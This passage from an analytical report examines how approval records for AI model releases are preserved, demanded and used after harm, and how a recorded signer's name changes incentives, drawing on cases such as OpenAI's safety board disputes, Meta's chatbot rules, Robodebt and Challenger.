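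Tarnside could use measured abilities instead, sending Castellan any update that raises the model's success rate on hacking requests above 3%. This keeps the most useful features of a change control plan, which are limits fixed in advance, an agreed test and a comparison with the version the approver examined. But it works only for dangers that Tarnside has thought of and knows how to measure. An update could pass every test and still be much better at something nobody tested, such as manipulating lonely customers.

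The NHS's division of work offers a way to handle a model with many uses. Tarnside could sign for the dangers common to every use, and each customer could sign for its own use. A hospital that wants Tarn-4 to summarise discharge letters has an intended use it can test. Its clinical safety officer could compare 500 summaries with the original letters, count the missing drug allergies and decide whether the number is acceptable. But the officer would need Tarnside's test results to know where to look, and would need to know when Tarnside changed the model, because the hospital would have tested only the old version.

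The Qualified Person's role is harder to copy because it consists of comparing a batch with a specification that a regulator has already approved. If no regulator has approved a specification for Tarn-4, a certifier could only compare the model with Tarnside's own release policy, which the company can rewrite. Even so, a certifier whose refusal legally blocked the release would have a much stronger position than Osei, whose objection Castellan could overrule in two days.

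The Park doctrine applies least to AI releases. It holds executives responsible for violations of a particular law on food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, which does not cover a general-purpose model unless the model counts as one of those products. Extending the doctrine would first require a law that defines an unlawful release. Without one, prosecutors could prove that Castellan had the power to stop Tarn-4 but would have no violation to charge her with.

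## How approval records are used after harm

Even if prosecutors had no violation to charge Castellan with, Tarnside's board would ask to see her approval record after the hospital break-in, and the hospital's lawyers would demand it if the hospital sued.

### From preservation to judgment

Suppose the break-in happens on 14 January 2027 and the hospital phones Tarnside two days later. Under US law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Tarnside's lawyers send staff a *litigation hold*, an instruction to stop deleting anything about Tarn-4. But Tarnside normally deletes chat messages after 30 days, so messages from before 17 December are already gone, including any that Osei and Castellan exchanged in November. The approval record of 12 November survives because Tarnside keeps its decision log for longer.

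Required retention periods vary by industry. ISO 13485 requires device makers to keep records for at least the lifetime of the device or two years after its release, whichever is longer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to keep technical documents for ten years after the last device goes on sale, or fifteen for implants. A company in Tarnside's position would be wise to keep an approval record for as long as anyone can use the model or sue over it.

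The next step is to demand documents. A board can order its own staff to hand them over, while regulators and public inquiries can issue legal notices. In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents, a process called *discovery*. These demands can go well beyond the official log. According to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*, authors suing OpenAI over copyright argued in 2024 that it had to produce the texts and social media messages of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

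Investigators then compare the approval with the company's release policy and with what its engineers did, and work out who knew what. Castellan's written reply to Osei proves that she knew about the shortened testing by 11 November. If Osei had emailed her and she hadn't replied, investigators could show that the email arrived, but Castellan could say she never read it. Neither the email nor the reply would prove that the chief executive knew.

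### Privileged and destroyed documents

Tarnside could withhold some documents under *legal privilege*, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. If Castellan had asked the company's lawyer whether customers could sue over a release with four days of testing, Tarnside could probably withhold her question and the answer, but it could not withhold the fact that testing lasted four days. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into the approval record would not protect it, because Castellan wrote it to make a business decision.

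The privilege belongs to Tarnside, so new managers could waive it and disclose her email against her wishes. If Tarnside defended the release by saying that its lawyers had approved it, it would usually have to disclose their advice too. A company that records its reasons only in lawyers' memos can keep them from its opponents, but then it can't easily use them in its own defence.

Destroying documents is much riskier than withholding them. Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a US federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress passed this law in 2002, after Enron's auditor shredded papers about the failing energy company. In civil cases, federal judges can order a company to make up for carelessly losing electronic evidence. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to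 presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, or can decide the case against it. Tarnside would probably face no penalty for the November chats, which it deleted on its normal schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit, but it could lose the case if a manager deleted a message after the litigation hold.

### The Deployment Safety Board at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, and that GPT-4 was the first model above that level.

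According to Keach Hagey's 2025 reporting in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. She could discover this by comparing Altman's statement with the approvals, without testing the model or judging its safety.

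Checking approvals helped less with a test in India, because the directors did not know about it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Indian Bing users in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of the test when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

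Microsoft told The New York Times in June 2024 that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. After checking further, it confirmed that the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 that the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. The directors could have found the missed review themselves by regularly comparing the approvals with a list of everywhere the model was running.

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. It came up in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in a federal court in California. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath by video. According to TokenFeed, a news summary site, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a model from safety board review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with the general counsel,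 Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went to the safety board anyway. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, she describes a wider worry about Altman telling different people opposite things.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati and Molo agree that Altman misdescribed the requirement, but they appear to disagree about whether the review took place. A dated approval for GPT-4 Turbo would settle whether it did. Establishing whether Altman misdescribed the requirement would take a written opinion from the legal department, or a message in which Altman described one.

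Altman disputes the broader charge that he abandoned OpenAI's mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He can also point to a law firm's review of his brief dismissal in November 2023. According to OpenAI's published summary, the reviewers attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to act. Both accounts could be true if the directors worried less about the danger of the deployment than about not hearing of it.

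KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not establish what Altman said about the safety board or whether it was true.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta employees formally approved a document that still left doubt about who had made the most important decision. In August 2025 Reuters published details of the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what Meta's staff should treat as acceptable behaviour by its chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carries the Reuters report, describes more than 200 pages of rules, some of which permitted chatbots to flirt with children and engage them in romantic roleplay.

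According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". This is hard to reconcile with the approvals unless the approvers had missed those passages or understood them differently. A list of departments can't show which happened. If each approver had signed for particular chapters, Meta could have asked the person who signed for the chapter on children.

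Court filings in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta later linked the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to a related decision. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (January 2026) reported that, according to internal documents the state's attorney general had obtained, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes a message in which one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

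The filing also records that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors, and Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking" documents. The message about parental controls is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because its author was repeating what the group's leaders had said about him. The leaders could have misunderstood him or used his name to end an argument. An approval record with Zuckerberg's own reasons would have been much better evidence, whichever side it helped.

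In the New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). The lawsuit was over misleading statements about safety, sexual exploitation of children and addictive design, according to Fortune (2026). The jury did not have to decide who had approved minors' access to chatbots, so the claim about Zuckerberg remains an allegation.

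### Legal advice in the Robodebt scheme

Investigators went much further in reconstructing an Australian decision about automated welfare debts. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for benefit recipients it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and often assumed they had earned it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation treated her as earning $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, so the government could demand back benefits she was entitled to.

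This use of averaging was unlawful, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) had warned in writing in 2014, before it began, that it might not be lawful. In early 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would probably need new legislation. But Cabinet received a version of the plan stating that no new legislation was needed.

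A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, spent ten months on the affair. It used the legal advice, the briefing to Morrison and the Cabinet proposal to establish that the warning had existed and that Cabinet had not received it. In its *Report* (2023), the commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he had not asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The New Daily (2023) reports that Morrison, who had since been prime minister, called the findings against him wrong and "contradicted by clear documentary evidence". The commission also criticised Christian Porter, a later minister, for not promptly asking his department for advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017. It thought the advice would probably have exposed the problem and ended the scheme.

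The commission found it much harder to establish what people had been thinking. The papers did not record every conversation between officials or what each of them understood when the warning no longer appeared, so the commission relied on inference and on witnesses' memories of events from seven or eight years earlier.

In a sealed section of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate because the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct and the NACC could not impose sanctions itself (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It reversed that decision after an independent reconsideration. It then examined the earlier evidence, demanded more documents and heard from more than 40 witnesses (National Anti-Corruption Commission,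 2026).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. This does not flatly contradict the Royal Commission, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

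The records mattered most in the case of Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of DSS. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked the department for information about the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the reply. Investigators could compare the request, the reply and the legal advice, but they still had to decide whether she had omitted the advice on purpose.

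The commissioner also considered whether to refer Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, for prosecution. The investigation had evidence that he always knew the proposal involved averaging, but the commissioner thought reasonable doubt would remain about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind, and did not refer him. Witnesses must answer a Royal Commission's questions even if the answers incriminate them, so prosecutors generally can't use those answers against them, which makes such cases harder to prove. Documents written at the time therefore matter more in a criminal trial than they did at the inquiry.

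Neither of the two officials found corrupt will face a criminal referral. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

To make such a warning harder to lose, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. It also recommended attaching any legal advice on that question to the version sent to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. An AI company could require staff to attach the safety team's report to a release proposal, so that the approver does not have to rely on somebody else's summary.

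### Lawsuits over shortened testing at OpenAI

Courts may soon have to examine how OpenAI approved a model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's 2024 release to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI (2026)*, a complaint filed in June 2026, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week.

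OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. In 2024, OpenAI told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o's safety process, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

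The Carrier complaint also quotes an employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The quote first appeared in the same Washington Post report, which did not name the employee. It suggests pressure to release but does not establish who set the date. The families would need OpenAI's original testing schedule, the safety team's objections and the final approval to prove that Altman overruled anyone.

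How much those documents matter depends partly on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. If it's a product, the families could win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that anyone was careless. If it's a service, they would have to rely more on proving negligence, so evidence that an executive had ignored a warning would matter more.

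In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the cases. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (2026)*, includes *Raine*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. They were still pending, so the claim that Altman shortened the testing remains an allegation.

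In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes allegations that the company rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment.

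### When people stop writing things down

Employees who see colleagues' messages used as evidence may write fewer messages themselves. Jurors at the Musk trial saw a text that Murati sent Altman during his dismissal in 2023, which read "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Someone in her position might now phone instead of texting. At Tarnside, Osei might raise her objection in conversation instead of in writing, or soften "we haven't tried attacks that last more than a day" to "further testing may be beneficial". Castellan would then have less information when she made her decision, whether or not any harm followed.

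For years, Google let employees hold chats that disappeared after 24 hours, and it did not switch off the deletion when lawsuits began. In a case brought by Epic Games, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. In a different case in 2024, a second federal judge criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" but did not punish it for the missing messages.

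A document can also be left in draft. In 2018 an outside law firm gave DSS a draft opinion that Robodebt's use of averaging was unlawful. The department never had the opinion finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

Greater secrecy might encourage people to write more candidly. Governments use this argument to keep Cabinet papers confidential, and Australia's government rejected the Royal Commission's suggestion to end the papers' special exemption from freedom of information requests. But if Tarnside could keep Osei's objection secret from everyone outside the company, the hospital would struggle to find out about it.

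The alternative is to penalise missing records. In December 2021 US regulators fined JPMorgan's securities business and related companies $200 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones and WhatsApp without keeping the messages. The regulators did not have to prove that the messages concealed wrongdoing. Such a rule gives employees a reason to use official channels, but it does not cover what they say to each other in person.

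## How a recorded name changes the signer's incentives

Employees who expect investigators to read their messages may write fewer of them. An approver who expects investigators to find her name may also become more careful about what she approves, which is one of the main reasons for recording names. A simple model helps predict when a recorded name should make approvers more careful, when it might make little difference, and when it might lead to worse decisions.

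### When it pays to refuse

Suppose Castellan has to decide whether to release Tarnside's next model. A release this quarter would earn her a £50,000 bonus. If the model caused serious harm, she could lose much more, but only if investigators traced the decision to her and somebody punished her.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *B* | What she gains by approving |
| *p* | The chance that the release causes serious harm |
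| *q* | The chance that investigators trace the decision to her |
| *r* | The chance that she is punished once they do |
| *L* | What the punishment costs her, including lost pay and career |

Her expected loss is *p* × *q* × *r* × *L*. If she considers only her own interests, she approves when *B* is larger than this. She therefore refuses when the chance of harm is above a threshold, *p*\*:

*p*\* = *B* ÷ (*q* × *r* × *L*)

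The figures below are invented. They assume that *B* is £50,000 and *r* is 0.5.

| Situation | *q* | *L* | Castellan refuses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody records who approved | 0.1 | £1 million | She never refuses |
| The record names her | 0.9 | £1 million | 11% |
| Five signers share the loss | 0.9 | £200,000 each | 56% |

Without a record, her expected loss is at most £50,000 even if harm is certain, so it never exceeds her bonus. Recording her name makes her refuse the more dangerous releases. Adding four more names undoes much of this effect if the signers split the loss but each still receives a full bonus. If they also split the bonus, the threshold for refusing returns to an 11% chance of harm.

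The model leaves out conscience. Castellan may refuse to sign because she does not want anyone to get hurt, and in that case recording her name matters less. She also has to estimate *p*, and she may get it wrong however much she stands to lose.

The 11% threshold may not be right either. If the release is worth £1 million to the public and the possible harm would cost £20 million, Tarnside should refuse when the chance of harm is above 5%. Castellan would still approve a release with an 8% chance of harm.

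### When the harm is larger than the signer can pay for

If the possible harm rises to £20 billion, the acceptable chance of harm falls from 5% to 0.005%, but Castellan's threshold stays at 11% because she has no more to lose than before.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it owns. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from that of defendants nobody can find. Recording Castellan's name makes her easier to find, but she still couldn't pay £20 billion.

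The legal test for punishing her also matters. Suppose Shavell's person with $30,000 could spend $2,700 on precautions that cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. The precautions are worthwhile because they prevent $8,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, the person must pay for any accident they cause, even if they were careful. The precautions then reduce their expected payment from $3,000 to $600, which saves less than the precautions cost, so they don't take them. Under a negligence rule, careful people pay nothing, so the precautions save the full $3,000 and the person takes them.

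The "reasonable steps" test for British senior managers resembles the negligence rule. It can therefore motivate managers to take precautions even if they could never pay for the harm, provided the regulator can distinguish real precautions from paperwork. But if *L* is small enough, precautions still won't be worth the effort to the manager.

Insurance can reduce *L* further. If Tarnside promises to cover 80% of Castellan's losses, her share falls to £200,000 and her threshold rises to 56%, as it did with five signers. Shavell finds that insurance need not make people careless if insurers can observe how careful they are and set the price accordingly. An insurer could check that a company had installed a safety device, but might struggle to judge how well it trained its staff. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) applies the same distinction to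 laws that require insurance. An approval record could help Castellan's insurer charge her more for approving a release after four days of testing than after ten.

Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money, but Shavell notes that they are costly to impose. They also have an upper limit, because a court cannot make a prison sentence a thousand times longer when a release harms a thousand times as many people. Safety regulation avoids this difficulty by requiring precautions before the release, but regulators must know which ones to require.

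### A file that protects the signer

Castellan can also make punishment less likely without making the model safer, for example by commissioning a reassuring report from consultants after she has decided to approve. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) describes managers who hire consultants this way so that they have someone to blame if the decision fails. If the report reduces *r* from 0.5 to 0.05, Castellan will again never refuse, even though the record still names her.

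Other entries have the opposite effect. If Osei's written objection raises *r* to 0.8, Castellan's threshold falls to about 7%. Castellan therefore has a reason to include the consultants' report and leave out the objection. Tarnside could counter this by letting Osei enter objections herself and preventing Castellan from editing them.

Work that protects the signer can also protect the public. Six more days of testing would make Castellan's decision easier to defend and might reveal a dangerous fault. The consultants' report would not reduce *p*, because she had already decided to approve the deployment regardless of its findings.

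### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that rubber seals called O-rings would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time.

In a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later testified that a senior executive told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, Joe Kilminster, a vice president, returned to the call and recommended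 launching.

NASA asked Thiokol to put its launch recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that NASA had also asked for a signature, which he did not consider normal. He expected to have to sign, and he refused. Thiokol's Joe Kilminster signed instead. McDonald wrote in notes published by the commission that the fax arrived at 11.27 p.m. and that he was surprised to find no temperature limit in it. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

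McDonald was thinking about having to answer for the launch. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry. But he also thought the launch was dangerous and that the engineers who understood the seals should make the recommendation, so his refusal to sign is not clear evidence that fear of an inquiry makes people careful.

KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) reports that McDonald believed he was risking his job and career by refusing. Thiokol demoted him after he told the commission about the engineers' opposition, then promoted him to vice president after a congressman proposed barring the company from future NASA contracts. In the model, *B* has to include whatever the signer would lose by refusing.

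McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, because NASA accepted another signature. If either of two people can approve a release, the less cautious one effectively sets the threshold. A company could even choose a signer who is unlikely to refuse. A junior manager at Tarnside with the same bonus but only £100,000 to lose would never refuse.

It is unclear whether anything like this happened at Thiokol. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported that McDonald usually signed the consent form. McDonald denied that his supervisor had overruled him.

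The request for a signature came too late to make Thiokol more careful, because Kilminster had already announced the new recommendation. But it gave NASA's managers a document they could use to defend themselves. Whatever their motives, the fax reduced *r* for them and did nothing about the cold seals.

What the signer has to certify may matter as much as who signs. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they were not, and he couldn't. Kilminster would have found the form harder to complete if it had required evidence that the seals would work at 26°F. The coldest seal tests Mulloy cited were at 30°F, and they did not use a complete joint.

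### Refusing for the wrong reasons

A bigger threat does not always improve decisions. If Castellan had £4 million to lose, she would refuse any release with more than about a 3% chance of harm, including some that fall below the 5% threshold and would do more good than harm.

Artinger and colleagues call a decision defensive when a manager chooses an option she believes is second best for the organisation because it protects her. The 950 managers they surveyed in a German public administration said that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important recent decisions were defensive. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study a similar problem among Italian officials, who may avoid making a decision at all for fear of personal loss.

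Refusing to approve a release is tempting because the people harmed by the refusal are hard to identify. If Petrie had refused to release PleuraFlag, some patients with collapsed lungs would have waited longer for treatment, but none of them would have known to blame her. A company can partly correct this incentive by recording refusals as carefully as approvals, including an estimate of what users lose by waiting.

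Excessive caution may be a smaller danger at a company that pays people to release products quickly. Defensive decisions can also be reckless. Artinger and colleagues describe, for example, investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying. An AI executive might likewise approve a model she distrusts because competitors have released similar ones and she expects nobody to single her out if it fails.

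Artinger and colleagues identify a major cause of defensive decisions as teams that look for someone to blame when something fails. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) adds experimental evidence that managers decide more defensively when they feel unsafe and distrust their leader. This is a problem for accountability, which requires the possibility of consequences. One answer is to judge Castellan on the evidence she had when she signed, which the approval record preserves. She could then approve a reasonable risk without expecting to be punished every time one turned out badly.

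### Deciding what a good reviewer would decide

Reviewers may also worry about looking incompetent. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, uses a mathematical model to explain how observing an expert's decisions can make those decisions worse. The expert in the model cares only about appearing able and does not know their own ability.

Prat's main example is abstract, but it can be applied to release reviews. Suppose half of all reviewers are able and half of all models are dangerous. An able reviewer recognises every dangerous model but can only guess about sound ones. Other reviewers guess about both. If they all follow their own judgment, able reviewers are right three-quarters of the time and the others half the time, which averages to five times in eight.

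Now suppose the company records every decision, and later testing reveals which models were dangerous. If it assumes that reviewers are following their own judgment, it will estimate the chance that a reviewer is able as follows:

| Recorded decision | The model was dangerous | The model was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Approve | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Refusing a model never makes a reviewer look worse than approving it, and sometimes makes them look better, so even a reviewer who thinks the model is sound will refuse it. When every reviewer refuses every model, only half the decisions are right, and the company learns nothing about which reviewers are competent.

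If only the accuracy of each reviewer's decision were visible, and not the decision itself, reviewers would do best by following their own judgment, and would again be right five times in eight. The pressure could also favour approval, if able reviewers were known for recognising sound models that others feared. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) find a related trade-off, in which visibility makes people contribute more to the common good but makes their behaviour less informative.

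Prat's result depends on able reviewers being much better at judging one kind of model than the other. If able reviewers wrongly refused no more than a quarter of sound models, they could safely be honest, and recording decisions would help the company identify which reviewers are able. A company also cannot hide Castellan's approval, because everyone can see that the model is on sale.

The people who control reviewers' careers could, however, see individual reviewers' advice later. Castellan needs Osei's objection before the release, but whoever decides on her promotion could wait until there is evidence about whether she was right. Prat finds that fear of failure discourages conformity, so it is safer to reveal decisions when observers can also see the results. A decision log should therefore include what happened after each release. Without that information, Osei could build a good reputation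 just by agreeing with what her managers expected.

### Signing without reading

Castellan may be willing to refuse and still not read what she signs. Suppose a routine update has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. With *q* at 0.9, *r* at 0.5 and *L* at £1 million, her expected loss is £450. If reading the file would take two days that she values at £2,000, she will sign it unread, even if reading it would prevent any harm. But over 200 such updates, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 18%.

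The company could send the signer fewer updates and let other managers approve minor ones. It could also check her decisions before anything goes wrong. If an auditor asked her to explain one approval in twenty, and she lost £50,000 whenever she could not, each approval she signed without reading the file would cost her another £2,500 on average, which would give her a reason to read it.

Reading the file would not help if it omitted the danger. Earlier in January 1986, Kilminster and Mulloy had signed certificates that Challenger's boosters were ready to fly. According to the commission, neither the certificates nor the "several inches of paper" from the readiness reviews mentioned the O-ring problem. NASA had placed a restriction on launches after seal damage in 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row, but the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know this.

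These omissions don't prove that anyone signed carelessly, since the commission thought managers at Kilminster's and Mulloy's level did not regard the damage as critical. A form that required them to list every waiver would still have given their superiors a chance to disagree.

### Blame without control

A named signer may also take the blame for something she could not prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to people who operate automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

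Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Early news coverage concentrated on their mistake more than on the design of the control room or the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

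Elish writes about operators, but the idea can be extended to some approvers who have just as little control. Castellan would be one if the chief executive had already announced the launch date and would replace her for refusing. Her signature would then put her career at risk without changing the chance of harm. It might also protect the chief executive, because investigators who already have a name may stop looking for another.

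Blame is not always misplaced in this way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed its software rather than the technicians who operated it. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified the fault. Elish argues that moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, when people know less about its causes.

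A good approval record could give investigators some of those facts sooner. But a manager who is afraid to refuse may also be afraid to write down that she had no choice. Tarnside could prevent that problem for Castellan by requiring the chief executive to sign whenever the chief executive sets the launch date.

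## Evidence on whether recorded approval changes risk-taking

Castellan may not respond to a recorded name as the incentive model predicts. She might care more about her reputation than her bonus, or rarely think about investigators. Researchers have studied people in comparable positions, including students in laboratory experiments, central bankers and nineteenth-century bank managers.

Hardly any of these studies tested an approval record as a whole. Some examined the effect of letting outsiders learn a person's name, and others the effect of recording the discussion, giving managers more to lose, or requiring people to sign. A result for one of these may not hold for the others. For example, evidence that naming Castellan makes her careful would not help Tarnside decide whether to publish her reasons as well.

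### Having to explain a decision

Psychologists usually test accountability by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgments and telling the rest that their answers are confidential. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case and varied its order. Participants who did not expect to justify their views gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told before reading that they would have to do so avoided this mistake, but those told only afterwards did not.

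In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment. People who know what the audience wants tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

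Tarnside meets few of these conditions. Castellan knows that the chief executive wants the model released on time, so having to answer to him could make her less critical of it. Having her answer to an outside reviewer whose opinion she could not predict would probably work better. Tarnside should also name her as the approver before she reads the test reports, because someone who is asked to sign the night before a launch may already have made up her mind.

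Accountability can also make judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people made predictions from useful information mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details had more influence on those who had to justify their predictions. A signer who has to explain herself might similarly give too much weight to minor points in a long file. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

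Most of these experiments used students, who risked little more than embarrassment. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes one in which professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Although this was also a simulation, it suggests that experienced managers can have the same problem.

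### Judging the process or the result

An organisation can judge a signer on how she made a decision or on how it turned out. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two in 1992. Participants chose which of two beers should receive extra marketing money, learned that their choice had sold badly, and then divided a second sum between the products. Those who expected to be asked how they made their decisions put less of the second sum into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results.

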